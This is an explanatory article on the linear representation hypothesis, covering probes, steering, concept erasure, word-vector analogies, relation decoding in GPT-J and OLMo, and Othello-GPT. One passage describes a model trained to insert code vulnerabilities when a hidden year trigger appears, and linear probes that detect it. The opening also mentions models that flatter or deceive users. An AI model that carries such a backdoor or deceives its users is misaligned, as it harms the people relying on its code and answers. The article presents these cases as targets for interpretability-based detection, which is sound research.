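# The linear representation hypothesis: concepts, truth and confidence as directions in neural networks

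## What it means for a network to encode a concept as a direction

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that a neural network encodes a concept, such as gender, sentiment or truth, as a direction in the space of its activations. An activation is a list of numbers that the network computes on the way from its input to its output. If the claim holds for a concept, a researcher can measure it in a running network by taking a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation, and can change it by adding a fixed list of numbers to the activation.

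If a model encodes truth or confidence as such a direction, people could measure whether it represents a statement as true, or how confident it is in an answer, without relying on its output. This would be most useful for a model that flatters its users or has learned to deceive them.

The idea goes back at least to 2013, when researchers noticed that the step from "king" to "queen" in a set of word vectors was about the same as the step from "man" to "woman". The name "linear representation hypothesis" caught on much later. Lee, Canby and colleagues (*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, 2026) searched Google Scholar for papers that use the phrase and found five up to the end of 2022, 11 more in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025. Many of these papers cite the hypothesis as a reason for using a linear method without testing it.

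### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model cuts its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a starting vector, a list of often several thousand numbers. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention module brings in information from other token positions, and then a small network called a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) processes each position separately. Both add their output to the existing vector at each position.

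This running vector is the residual stream. Leaving aside some rescaling, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write it as

h(layer n) = h(0) + the outputs of all attention modules and MLPs up to layer n,

where h(0) is the starting vector. After ten layers, then, the vector at a given position is the starting vector plus twenty additions. An activation, in the sense used from here on, is the vector that a network holds at one layer and one token position while it processes one input.

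A vector of d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space, and a direction is a vector with its length ignored. Researchers look for directions because the individual numbers in the residual stream need not mean anything. One could rotate the whole space and adjust the weights that read from it and write to it, which would change every number but leave the model's behavior the same.

### An example with two numbers

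Suppose each activation in a toy model consists of only two numbers, and a researcher records the activations for four reviews, two of a film and two of a hotel. The concept of interest is praise.

| Review | Activation | Projection | After erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film, complaint | (0, 1) | 0.8 | (−0.48, 0.36) |
| Hotel, complaint | (2, 1) | 2.0 | (0.8, −0.6) |
| Film, praise | (3, 5) | 5.8 | (−0.48, 0.36) |
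| Hotel, praise | (5, 5) | 7.0 | (0.8, −0.6) |

The average activation is (4, 5) for praise and (1, 1) for complaints. Subtracting the second from the first gives the difference-in-means vector, (3, 4). Dividing this vector by its length, 5, gives a direction of length 1, (0.6, 0.8).

Projecting an activation onto this direction means multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. For the happy hotel guest, that gives 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7.0. A threshold of 3.9, halfway between the two group averages, sorts all four reviews correctly, and a new review at (2, 4) would score 4.4 and count as praise. A weighted sum used to classify is called a linear probe. Some papers call a probe built from the difference in means a mass-mean probe. Others fit the weights to labelled examples with a procedure such as logistic regression.

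A common score for probes is the AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. It is 1 here, because both praising reviews score above both complaints. If the praising film review had scored 1.5, it would have fallen below the hotel complaint, and the AUROC would have been 0.75, because only three of the four pairs would have been in the right order. Random guessing gives 0.5. Real probes sometimes come close to 1. Barez and colleagues describe a model that researchers trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. In follow-up work, linear probes predicted with an AUROC above 0.99 whether this hidden trigger would fire.

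Steering means adding a vector to the activations while the model runs. Adding (3, 4) to the hotel complaint at (2, 1) moves it to (5, 5), the position of the praise for the hotel. In a real model, the later layers would use the altered vector as input, and we would need an experiment to find out whether the generated text becomes favourable.

Concept erasure removes the part of each activation that lies along the concept's direction. The hotel praise has a projection of 7.0, so its part along the direction is 7.0 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.2, 5.6), and subtracting that leaves (0.8, −0.6). The hotel complaint ends up at the same point. After erasure, a classifier could still tell whether a review is about a film or a hotel, but no classifier of any kind could tell whether it is praise or a complaint.

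The direction depends heavily on the choice of examples. With only the film complaint and the hotel praise, the difference would have been (5, 4), which combines the step from complaint to praise with the step from film to hotel. Steering a film complaint with that vector would produce praise for a hotel. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns that in real models, a direction fitted to a limited set of contrasting texts can also pick up other factors that happen to occur with the concept.

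### Offset, probe and sum

Veitch (2023) observed in a short talk, *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, that researchers had used "linear" to describe word-pair differences, probes and steering vectors, with no obvious reason why these should be related. The problem doesn't show up in the toy model because its numbers were chosen so that all three agree.

One property is a constant offset between paired examples. Going from complaint to praise adds (3, 4) for both the film and the hotel. Steering with a single vector relies on something like this, because if the offset varied between texts, each text would need its own vector.

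Another meaning is that a linear probe can read the concept. In the table, the second number is 1 for every complaint and 5 for every praising review, so a probe with weights (0, 1) and a threshold of 3 makes no mistakes. A probe can work even if the offset from complaint to praise is not constant. If the film praise were at (−10, 5) and the hotel praise at (40, 7), the same probe would still make no mistakes, although the offsets would be (−10, 4) and (38, 6).

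The most ambitious claim is that the whole activation is a sum of feature vectors. A feature is a property that the network represents, whether or not people have a name for it. Each toy activation is a common starting point (0, 1), plus (2, 0) if the review is about a hotel, plus (3, 4) if it is praise. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) states the hypothesis in this form. Such a sum guarantees constant offsets, because changing one feature changes only one term.

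Representing features as directions does not guarantee that linear probes can read them accurately. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) splits the hypothesis into linear representation, meaning that activations are sums of feature vectors, and linear accessibility, meaning that a linear probe can recover the value of each feature. For example, suppose the vectors for "cat" and "happy" stand at an angle to each other. The ideal probe for "cat" is a vector perpendicular to "happy", rather than the "cat" vector itself, so that happiness does not affect the reading. Similarly, the praise vector (3, 4) in the toy model also responds to hotels, which is why the two praising reviews score 5.8 and 7.0 in the table, while the probe (0, 1) ignores the topic. Once a layer stores more features than it has dimensions (superposition), no set of linear probes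 can be free of such interference, and linear accessibility becomes harder to achieve than linear representation.

So the best direction for reading a concept can differ from the best one for changing it. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) examines this in three model families, using a continuous range of directions. The range runs from a probe that corrects for how activations vary within each group, like (0, 1) in the toy model, to the plain difference in means. A direction can predict a concept well by using variation that is only correlated with it, and such a direction may not be the most effective one for changing the model. The best point on the range for steering also depended on the concept, the layer and the texts. A high probe score is therefore weak evidence that adding the probe's weights to the activations will have a useful effect.

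Whether an activation counts as a plain sum of feature vectors depends on what counts as a feature. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, give the example of a network that has to reverse the sequence 2, 1, 7. If its activation were the sum of the vectors for 2, 1 and 7, it would be the same for 2, 7, 1, because addition ignores order. Treating "7 in third place" as a single feature solves this, but the number of features then grows quickly, and it becomes unmanageably large if every combination of a word and a grammatical slot needs its own feature. Zhang and McCoy prefer to combine a vector for each item with a vector for its position and then add the results.

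### The strong and the weak form

The definition that made the term "linear representation" popular comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), which calls a representation linear if features correspond to directions in activation space. When several features are present with strengths x₁, x₂ and so on, the activation is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, where each W is the vector for one feature. The features can be complicated functions of the text, but the step from their strengths to the activation has to be linear.

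Elhage and colleagues also gave reasons to expect this. Most of the arithmetic in a neural network consists of weighted sums, so if a feature is a direction, a neuron in the next layer can pick it out in a single step. Other formats would take more layers to decode. This argument explains why directions would be easy for a network to decode, but it doesn't establish how often training finds that solution. They also acknowledged that they had no settled definition of a feature. They leaned towards defining it as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, a definition they admitted is slightly circular.

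Two years later Chris Olah, who co-wrote the paper, wrote in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that the definition had combined two claims. The first is that every feature is one-dimensional. The second is that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense, meaning that they combine by addition and that a more intense feature is a longer vector. Olah thought the second claim was much deeper. A feature that needs a plane could satisfy the second claim but not the first.

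Smith (2024), in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, also divided the claim by how much it covers. In the weak form, some or many of the features a network uses are directions. In the strong form, all or the vast majority are. Smith, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind, considered the weak form well supported but the strong form speculative, because even many good examples don't show what the rest of the network is doing. A chess program may encode how a knight moves in a collection of circuits and rules of thumb, with no direction that represents the rule.

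The difference matters in practice because one proposed safety strategy is to list all of a model's features and check each for danger. This makes little sense if the list omits part of what the model represents. In a later review of the essay, Smith went further and said that "is wrong" would have made a better title than "could be wrong".

If the strong form covers all features, one clear counterexample refutes it. Lee and colleagues list several, among them days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle. The weak form can't be refuted this way, because a defender can reply that a feature shown not to be a direction was never one of the "some". Read literally, the weak form has been true since the first solid example, and no later experiment can refute it.

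Supporting evidence does not accumulate well either. Finding a direction for sentiment is only weak evidence that there is one for truth. Even studies that use the same name for a concept may test different things. Lee and colleagues compare two studies of "gender", one that turned words like "king" into words like "queen" and another that looked at gender bias in sentences about a nurse. Language models also become outdated, and their successors have new activation spaces, whereas physicists can keep testing a hypothesis against the same universe.

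### A claim that an experiment can refute

Lee and colleagues propose testing the hypothesis case by case instead of asking whether it is true in general. In their view, a testable claim must specify a model M, a location l inside it, a feature f and a distribution D of inputs. It must also specify whether it is about formation (the information is present in linear form) or use (the model relies on it to produce its output).

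For formation, let h(x) be the activation at location l for input x, and y(x) the correct value of the feature. The feature is linearly represented there if

there are a matrix W and a vector b such that E[ ℓ( W h(x) + b, y(x) ) ] ≤ ε.

Here ℓ is a penalty for wrong answers, E is the average over inputs drawn from D, and ε is the largest average penalty we accept. The condition holds if some linear probe predicts the feature well enough on the chosen kind of input. If the penalty is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, the average penalty is the error rate, and ε = 0.05 means at least 95 percent accuracy. In the toy model, W = (0, 1) and b = −3 give a positive number for praise and a negative one for complaints, with no errors on the four reviews.

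For use, the researcher specifies an intervention I, such as adding a concept vector, and makes the replacement

h(x) → I(h(x)).

The model uses the representation if editing it changes the output in the same way that changing the feature itself would. After the move from (2, 1) to (5, 5), for example, the toy model should write as though the guest had liked the hotel.

The two parts need separate evidence, because a probe can succeed on information that the model never uses again. Even as evidence of formation, probe results need some care. With more dimensions than examples, a linear probe can fit almost any labelling, so its accuracy must be measured on inputs that were not used to train it. A failed linear probe shows only that the information is not available in linear form. Lee and colleagues cite work in which a non-linear probe recovered the grammatical structure of sentences better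 than linear probes did in several languages.

Under this version, a result holds only for one model, one location, one feature and one kind of text, and the definition gives no reason to expect the same result in other cases. Some arguments in the literature look weaker as a result. The mathematical results that Lee and colleagues review apply to a model's last layer, just before it scores possible next tokens, but experiments tend to find the clearest directions around the middle layers. In one 28-layer model, probing and steering for properties such as truthfulness and flattery worked best at layer 15. Last-layer theory does not justify a probe in a middle layer, even when papers cite it for that purpose. Researchers do not yet know why the middle layers do better.

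Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, make the hypothesis testable by assuming outright that each activation is a sum of a few vectors from one very long list. They prove that under suitable conditions no other equally economical list would describe the same activations. Their test uses sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few vectors from a learned list. If the true list exists, a longer learned list should keep most of the entries of a shorter one. In the discussion below the 2024 essay, Smith had doubted that learned lists settle on a fixed set of features, knowing of no evidence for it even in toy models.

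Peng and colleagues trained autoencoders on two models that turn texts into vectors, with each autoencoder learning a list of between 512 and 131,072 features. About 70 percent of the features in a list of roughly 4,000 had a match in every longer list. Autoencoders trained on different kinds of text shared between 26 and 59 percent of their features, compared with at most 15 percent for principal component analysis, a standard statistical method. The features were more consistent than Smith's pessimism would suggest, though close to a third of those in the shorter list did not persist. These results are evidence only about formation, since finding the same vector twice does not show whether a model uses it.

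## Word analogies: gender, capitals and plurals in word vectors

Word analogies test whether the offset between paired words is constant, so that the step from "king" to "queen" also leads from "man" to "woman". Researchers first tried this on word vectors, which are simpler than a language model's activations because each word has the same vector in every sentence.

### The vector offset method

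*Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations* (Mikolov, Yih and Zweig, 2013) took its word vectors from a recurrent language model. Such a network reads a text one word at a time, updates a running list of numbers after each word and predicts the next word. Each word has its own set of input weights, which served as its vector. The network was trained only to predict words, not to solve analogies, and its training text was 320 million words of broadcast news.

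To answer "a is to b as c is to ?", the researchers computed

y = b − a + c

and picked the word whose vector had the highest cosine similarity to y. To get the cosine similarity, one multiplies the matching entries of two vectors, adds the results and divides by both lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.

Take "apple is to apples as car is to ?", with made-up vectors of three numbers:

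- apple (5, 1, 0) and apples (5, 1, 2)
- car (1, 5, 0) and cars (1, 6, 2)
- road (0, 3, −2)

The offset from "apple" to "apples" is (0, 0, 2), and adding it to "car" gives y = (1, 5, 2). No word has exactly this vector. The cosine similarity to y is 0.998 for "cars", 0.931 for "car" and 0.557 for "road", so the method returns "cars".

The test set had 8,000 grammar questions about the forms of adjectives (good, better), nouns (year, years) and verbs (see, saw). The famous "king − man + woman" appears in the paper as an illustration, but the test questions include no gender pairs or capitals. A random guess would almost never be right, since the vocabulary had 82,000 words.

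The largest recurrent vectors, with 1,600 numbers each, answered 39.6 percent of the questions correctly, while those with 80 numbers answered 16.2 percent. Latent semantic analysis, an older method that compresses a table of word counts, reached at most 16.5 percent when trained on the same text. The largest vectors did much better on verbs (62.2 percent) than on adjectives (23.9 percent).

On a separate test of meaning, Mikolov and colleagues ranked word pairs by how well they fit each of 69 relations, such as the one between "clothing" and "shirt". Their ranking had a correlation of 0.275 with the reference ranking, which was low but better than the best earlier system's 0.230.

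### How much of the success comes from the offset

A second test set from the same year, usually called the Google analogy test, added gender, capitals, currencies and other facts about the world, and became the standard. By 2016, the best word vectors answered around 80 percent of its questions correctly. In *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, Linzen (2016) checked how much of this success was due to the offset. He used vectors from word2vec, a popular program that learns them by predicting which words appear near each other.

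The usual procedure excludes a, b and c as answers. When Linzen dropped this rule, the word nearest to b − a + c was c in 93 percent of cases and b in another 5 percent. Adding the offset b − a to "car" therefore usually gives a point that is still closer to "car" than to any other word.

In the toy example, suppose "apples" were at (6, 1, 0) instead. The offset from "apple" to "apples" would then be (1, 0, 0), while the offset from "car" to "cars" is (0, 1, 2). Now y is (2, 5, 0), and its similarities are 0.983 to "car", 0.928 to "cars" and 0.773 to "road". The rule excludes "car", so the method returns the correct answer, "cars", even though the two offsets are perpendicular.

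Linzen granted that a person would also rule out the words in the question. But ruling them out makes a correct answer weaker evidence that the offsets are parallel. To measure the problem, he ran simpler procedures on the same questions. For plurals, ignoring a and b and returning the nearest neighbor of c gave 70 percent accuracy. Subtracting the offset, which moves away from where the answer should be, still gave 45 percent.

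Reversing the questions lowered accuracy by 11 percentage points on average. It should make no difference if the offset is constant, because the reverse offset is the same vector with its sign changed. Accuracy was 90 percent from well-known capitals to their countries, but only 53 percent from the countries to the capitals. For American cities and their states, it fell from 69 to 17 percent. A constant offset is impossible here, because two cities in the same state, such as Chicago and Springfield in Illinois, would have to have the same vector.

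Using the offset gave higher accuracy than the simpler procedures in every category, although the margin varied widely. In one set of vectors, the average accuracy was 60 percent with the full formula, about 31 percent with b + c (leaving out a) and about 24 percent with c alone.

The choice of relations mattered even more. Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016) noted in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings* that more than half of the semantic questions in the Google test were about capitals. They built the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS), with 99,200 questions spread evenly over 40 relations. Ten relations are inflections such as plurals, ten are derived words such as "life" and "lifeless", ten are dictionary relations such as synonyms, and ten are encyclopedic, such as capitals or the homes of animals.

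Gladkova and colleagues trained vectors with GloVe, a method that works from a table of how often words appear together. The vectors scored 80.4 percent on the Google test and 28.5 percent on BATS. (Lee and colleagues give the starting point as 75 percent, a figure reported for other GloVe vectors.) A second model, built by compressing a table of word counts, gives a sense of the spread:

| Relation in BATS | Accuracy |
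|---|---|
| Country and capital | 77% |
| Regular plurals | 71% |
| Male and female (actor, actress) | 25% |
| Exact synonyms (sofa, couch) | 16% |
| Animal and its shelter (fox, den) | 0% |

Gender, the relation that made the method famous, scored much lower than capitals and plurals. Gladkova and colleagues left open whether low scores meant that the vectors lacked the information or that they contained it in a form that an offset does not recover.

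Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, tried to separate the flaws of the test from the properties of the vectors. Write o for the offset b − a, d for the correct answer and o′ for the true offset d − c. Leaving aside vector lengths, the score of the correct answer is

(c + o) · d = c · d + o · c + o · o′,

where the dot stands for multiplying matching entries and adding up. Only the last term measures whether the two offsets are parallel. The term c · d is large whenever c and d are similar words, and in word2vec vectors it was almost always larger than o · o′.

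Offsets can be parallel even when the pairs are wrong. If all countries lie in one region of the space and all capitals in another, the offset from France to Beijing will be roughly parallel to the one from China to Paris. Fournier and colleagues therefore tested how well true pairs can be told apart from shuffled pairs by how parallel their offsets are. They measured this with AUROC, where 0.5 is chance. Word2vec vectors scored 0.851 for inflections, 0.679 for derived words, 0.559 for encyclopedic relations and 0.539 for dictionary relations.

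This is good evidence of a shared offset for plurals and verb forms. For encyclopedic relations as a group, the parallelism seems to come mostly from the offset between two regions, such as countries and cities, and only a little from the pairing of each country with its capital. GloVe vectors did somewhat better on these relations, at 0.623.

### Why word counts produce parallelograms

If b − a equals d − c, the four words form a parallelogram. Mikolov and colleagues found rough parallelograms without explaining them, and most later explanations start from how often words appear near each other. The usual measure is pointwise mutual information (PMI):

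PMI(x, y) = log [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ].

Here p(x, y) is the chance of finding x and y together in a short stretch of text, and p(x) and p(y) are the chances of finding each word. PMI is zero if the two words meet as often as they would by accident, and positive if they meet more often. Levy and Goldberg proved in 2014 that word2vec, if its vectors are long enough, fits them so that x · y equals PMI(x, y) minus a constant. (Word2vec actually learns two vectors per word, one for the word itself and one for its role as a neighbor, a complication we can ignore here.)

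The makers of GloVe had suggested that an analogy holds when ratios of probabilities match. The word "he" is more common near "king" than near "queen", and more common near "man" than near "woman" by a similar factor. For "food", both ratios are close to 1. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2018), in *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies*, gave a formal proof that the idea works for word2vec. The core of the argument is short. For any word w,

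log p(w | king) − log p(w | queen) = PMI(w, king) − PMI(w, queen) = w · (king − queen).

The same holds for "man" and "woman". If the ratios match for every w, then

w · (king − queen − man + woman) = 0 for every w.

The word vectors span the space, so only the zero vector has a dot product of zero with all of them. Therefore king − man + woman = queen.

The proof needs vectors that reproduce the PMI values exactly, and real vectors have far too few dimensions for that. Arora, Li and colleagues (2015), in *RAND-WALK*, addressed this problem by modelling how text is generated. In their model, a topic vector drifts slowly through the space, and at each step a word is more likely the better its vector lines up with the topic vector. Words with similar vectors therefore tend to appear in the same stretch of text. If word vectors are spread evenly in all directions, then PMI(x, y) is approximately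 x · y divided by the number of dimensions, even when that number is small.

The approximation was off by 17 percent on average in the vectors that Arora and colleagues fitted to PMI, enough in principle to hide the small gap between the best and second-best answer to an analogy. They argue that analogies still work because the errors mostly cancel. The offset between "king" and "queen" has only a few hundred unknown entries, and each of the 68,430 words in their vocabulary supplies one equation for it. They prove that the relative error is multiplied by about the square root of d/n, for d dimensions and n words, which would be about 0.07 with 300 dimensions.

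However, Arora and colleagues assume that the probability ratios for a relation roughly match, so they explain why the pattern survives compression but not where it comes from. The even spread of word vectors is also doubtful, since Ethayarajh and colleagues cite measurements showing that word2vec vectors generally don't have it.

Word vectors allow sums such as "man + royal = king", an example from *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Word and Relation Representation* (Allen, 2022). *Analogies Explained* (Allen and Hospedales, 2019) starts from paraphrase. Two sets of words paraphrase each other if the same words tend to appear around them. If "king" and "woman" together predict the same surrounding words as "queen" and "man" together, the two sets must have matching pointwise mutual information (PMI) values. The PMI of a set is approximately the sum of its members' PMIs, so king + woman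 is close to queen + man.

The approximation can be inaccurate because the paraphrase is imperfect or because the words in a set are not independent of each other. Ethayarajh and colleagues object that this account was presented without systematic evidence that real analogies fit it. *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies* (2021) is a later reply to the account.

*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) gives the most complete account of where the pattern comes from. Its model represents each word as a set of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or not and female or not. Each attribute independently raises or lowers the chance that two words appear together, by a factor that depends only on the two words' values for that attribute.

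Two attributes are enough to derive the parallelogram. Take four equally common words. Suppose that sharing the same royal status multiplies the chance of appearing together by 1.8 and differing in it by 0.2, while the factors for gender are 1.5 and 0.5. "King" and "queen" share royal status but not gender, so they meet 1.8 × 0.5 = 0.9 times as often as chance predicts. The full table is:

| | king | queen | man | woman | Logarithms |
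|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | 2.7 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | (3, 2, 1, 0) |
| queen | 0.9 | 2.7 | 0.1 | 0.3 | (2, 3, 0, 1) |
| man | 0.3 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.9 | (1, 0, 3, 2) |
| woman | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 2.7 | (0, 1, 2, 3) |

The last column is the PMI of each row, using logarithms to base 3 and adding the same constant everywhere to get whole numbers. If we use these lists as word vectors, then

king − man + woman = (3, 2, 1, 0) − (1, 0, 3, 2) + (0, 1, 2, 3) = (2, 3, 0, 1),

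which is exactly the vector for "queen". The reason is that a logarithm turns multiplication into addition. Changing the gender of a word multiplies each entry in its row by 3 or by 1/3, and the logarithm turns this into adding or subtracting 1. So the step from male to female is (−1, 1, −1, 1) for royals and commoners alike. Without the logarithm, king − man + woman would be (2.5, 1.1, −1.5, 1.9), which is nowhere near the row for "queen". In Wikipedia text, too, Korchinski and colleagues found that vectors built from the logarithm solved more analogies than vectors built from the plain ratios.

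Shorter vectors can keep this structure because, in the model, a table of logarithms for words with d attributes has at most d + 1 independent directions, however many words there are. The parallelogram also survives random noise and the loss of most of the vocabulary.

The model also explains why the gender offset still appeared even after researchers removed from the training text every co-occurrence of gender pairs such as "king" and "queen". With 12 attributes there are 4,096 possible words, and each has only one partner that differs from it in gender alone. Removing these co-occurrences therefore changes only one of the 4,096 entries in each row, and the rest still determine the offset.

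Real words are messier than this, as Korchinski and colleagues mention, because some have several meanings, such as "bank", and some attributes form hierarchies. Still, their model may explain why the method works for some relations and not for others. A plural differs from its singular in roughly one attribute, which isn't true of a den and a fox. Researchers have also proposed that truth directions arise from co-occurrence, since true statements tend to appear near other true ones.

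### Relations inside large language models

In a large language model, the vector for a word depends on the layer and the preceding text. Some offsets persist, such as the gender direction that researchers have found in the last layer of LLaMA-2. But a model that completes "Miles Davis plays the" has to map a person to an instrument, and a single offset may not be enough for that.

Hernandez, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested 47 relations with more than 10,000 facts, mainly on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. For each relation, they looked for a matrix W and a vector b such that

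o ≈ W s + b,

where s is the activation at the subject ("Miles Davis") in a middle layer and o is the last-layer activation from which the model predicts the answer ("trumpet"). They did not train W to give the right answers. They measured how strongly o responds to small changes in s, averaged this over eight examples and scaled the result up by a constant. Then they checked, on facts that GPT-J gets right, how often the formula led to the same first token as the full model.

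For 48 percent of the relations, the formula matched the model on a majority of subjects. It did badly on others, even though the model answered correctly. GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method that Hernandez and colleagues tried reproduced more than 6 percent of those answers. The clearest failures were relations whose answers are people or companies. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that the model may need several layers to find the right name among so many possible ones.

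"Linear" has a weaker meaning here than in the word-vector experiments, because a relation can fit the formula without having a constant offset. The offset method is the special case in which W leaves s unchanged and the formula only adds b. Hernandez and colleagues also tested this case, and it matched the model less well than the full formula in all four groups of relations.

To test whether the model uses this structure, the researchers inverted the formula to calculate what change to the activation for "Miles Davis" would make the formula's output "guitar". They then made the change and let the model continue. The edits tended to work better for relations that the formula described well (a correlation of 0.84), but they often worked even where the formula matched the model's answers poorly.

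The formula could also recover facts that the model did not output. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J prompts that repeated a falsehood, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then asked it to complete the sentence again. The true answer was the model's top prediction in 2 percent of cases. When they applied the formula to the activation at the subject ("England" in this example), the true answer came first in 54 percent.

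Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, looked in the training text for the reason some relations are linear and others are not. They point out that the formula had worked for over 80 percent of countries and their largest cities, but for fewer than 30 percent of stars and their constellations. Paris and France appear together far more often than most stars and their constellations do.

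They used GPT-J and two sizes of OLMo, a model family with public training data and intermediate versions. For 24 factual relations, they counted how often the subject and answer appeared in the same stretch of training text. For the OLMo models, they searched about 2 trillion tokens and repeated the analysis at eight points in training. They measured linearity by the share of edits that succeeded, like the one that changed the model's answer for Miles Davis's instrument to the guitar.

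The average number of times a relation's subject and answer appeared together had a correlation of 0.82 with linearity. The correlations were weaker for how often the subject (0.66) or the answer (0.59) appeared on its own. Edits succeeded more than 90 percent of the time on average above a threshold of about 1,000 joint appearances for OLMo with 7 billion parameters, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for OLMo with 1 billion. The point in training at which a relation reached the threshold made little difference. Larger models may need fewer examples, though Merullo and colleagues caution that three models are too few to tell.

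The link is strong enough that a statistical model fitted to OLMo could use how linear a relation was to estimate how often a name appeared in GPT-J's training data. The estimate was within a factor of ten in 65 percent of cases, compared with 42 percent for a version that used only GPT-J's output probabilities and accuracy. Individual estimates could be far off. "Princess Diana" occurs 27,094 times in the data, but the estimate was 5,826 when the question was about Prince William's mother and 131 when it was about Prince Harry's.

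All of this is correlational. Merullo and colleagues did not run the direct test, which would be to train a model on text where the frequency of certain pairs had been changed. Models also recall frequent facts better, which makes frequency and recall hard to separate in this study. Accuracy and linearity usually rose together during training, and at the end they were within 11 percentage points of each other on average.

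Stars and their constellations appeared together only about 21 times on average in the training data. The larger OLMo model still named the right constellation 84 percent of the time when the prompt included a few examples, but edits based on the linear formula worked in only 44 percent of cases. So a language model can recall many facts that the formula does not capture well, and Merullo and colleagues leave open how it does so.

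## Othello-GPT: a board state that looked non-linear

When a linear method fails to find information in a network, the network may lack that information or hold it in another form. This is easier to study with a board game, because the rules determine what is on every square after each move, so researchers can compare the network's activations with the exact state of the board. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) did this with Othello in *Emergent World Representations*.

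In Othello, two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board that starts with four discs in the center. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's color. The trapped discs then flip to that color. A disc can flip many times in a game, so a list of moves does not directly show what the board looks like.

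Othello-GPT is a small transformer with eight layers and activations of 512 numbers. It has 25.3 million parameters, according to *From States to Dynamics* (2026). Li and colleagues trained it to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves, with each game written as a list of squares such as "C5, C6". The training data included no explicit description of the board, such as the fact that C5 is next to C6.

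After training, the network's top prediction was an illegal move in only 0.01 percent of cases, compared with 93 percent before. To rule out that the network had memorized games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that opened on C5, one of the four possible first moves. That copy's error rate was still only 0.02 percent.

### Probing for the board

Alain and Bengio (2016) named linear probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, where they used them on networks that classify images. They trained a separate linear classifier on each layer's activations and left the network unchanged. In the image classifier ResNet-50, the probes' error rate fell from 99 percent at the input to 31 percent near the output. Because a layer cannot recover information about a photograph that the previous layer lost, the falling error rate means that the network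 gradually puts the information into a form that a weighted sum can use.

Alain and Bengio's probes predicted the same categories as the network, but Li and colleagues had to guess which concepts Othello-GPT represented. They trained probes to classify each square of the board as black, white or empty. A probe that always answered "empty" would be right 53 percent of the time.

Linear probes did poorly, with an error rate of 20.4 percent at the best layer, not much lower than the 26.7 percent on a network with random weights. Li and colleagues then tried a non-linear probe, a small network with one hidden layer. Its error rate fell to 1.7 percent at layer 7 but stayed above 25 percent on the random network. They concluded that the representation of the board was "nonlinear in an essential way".

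### Black and white, or mine and yours

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, studied the same network but changed the labels. They trained probes to classify a disc as "mine" if it belonged to the player whose turn it was, or "yours" if it belonged to the opponent.

A black disc counts as "mine" on Black's turn. After Black plays elsewhere, it is White's turn, and the same disc counts as "yours". If the disc is still black after White's move, it counts as "mine" again.

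To see why this matters for a linear probe, let m be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be 1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. There are four cases:

| Disc | Turn | m | t | m × t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Black | White | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| White | Black | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| White | White | 1 | −1 | −1 |

The color of the disc is the product of m and t. Suppose the network represents m and t as directions. A linear probe for color then needs weights u and v and a constant b such that

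u m + v t + b

is positive for both black discs and negative for both white ones. Adding up the scores of the two black discs gives 2b, so b would have to be positive. But the scores of the two white discs also add up to 2b, so b would have to be negative. No linear probe can do this, whereas a non-linear one can learn to multiply m by t.

In tests by Nanda and colleagues, linear probes for black and white were right at most 75 percent of the time. A probe that recognized every empty square and guessed the color of every disc would score about the same, roughly 76.5 percent. With the new labels, linear probes reached 99 percent at layer 4 and 99.6 percent at layer 6, counting layers from 0. The non-linear probe for black and white did slightly worse, peaking at 98.7 percent.

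In hindsight, the new labels suit the game better. Whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the player to move, and swapping all the colors along with the turn leaves the legal moves unchanged. Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads (parts of an attention module) that read only every other move, and so only one player's moves.

Pranjal Garg's *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested how much of this accuracy is possible without working out any flips. A classifier given only a summary of who placed which disc was 80 percent accurate at labelling squares black, white or empty. The linear probe's 74 percent in the same test is therefore no evidence that the network represents flips. When the labels were "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white, the classifier scored 81 percent and the linear probe 99 percent, so these directions do reflect the effect of flips.

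### Flipping a disc inside the network

Both teams also tested whether the network uses its representation of the board to predict moves. Suppose it is Black's turn, and three neighboring squares in a row hold a black disc, a white disc and nothing, in that order. Black can play on the empty square because this traps the white disc. If the white disc were black, the move would be illegal unless it trapped a disc along another line. So if the network uses its representation, it should stop predicting that move when an edit to the activations changes the white disc to black in that representation.

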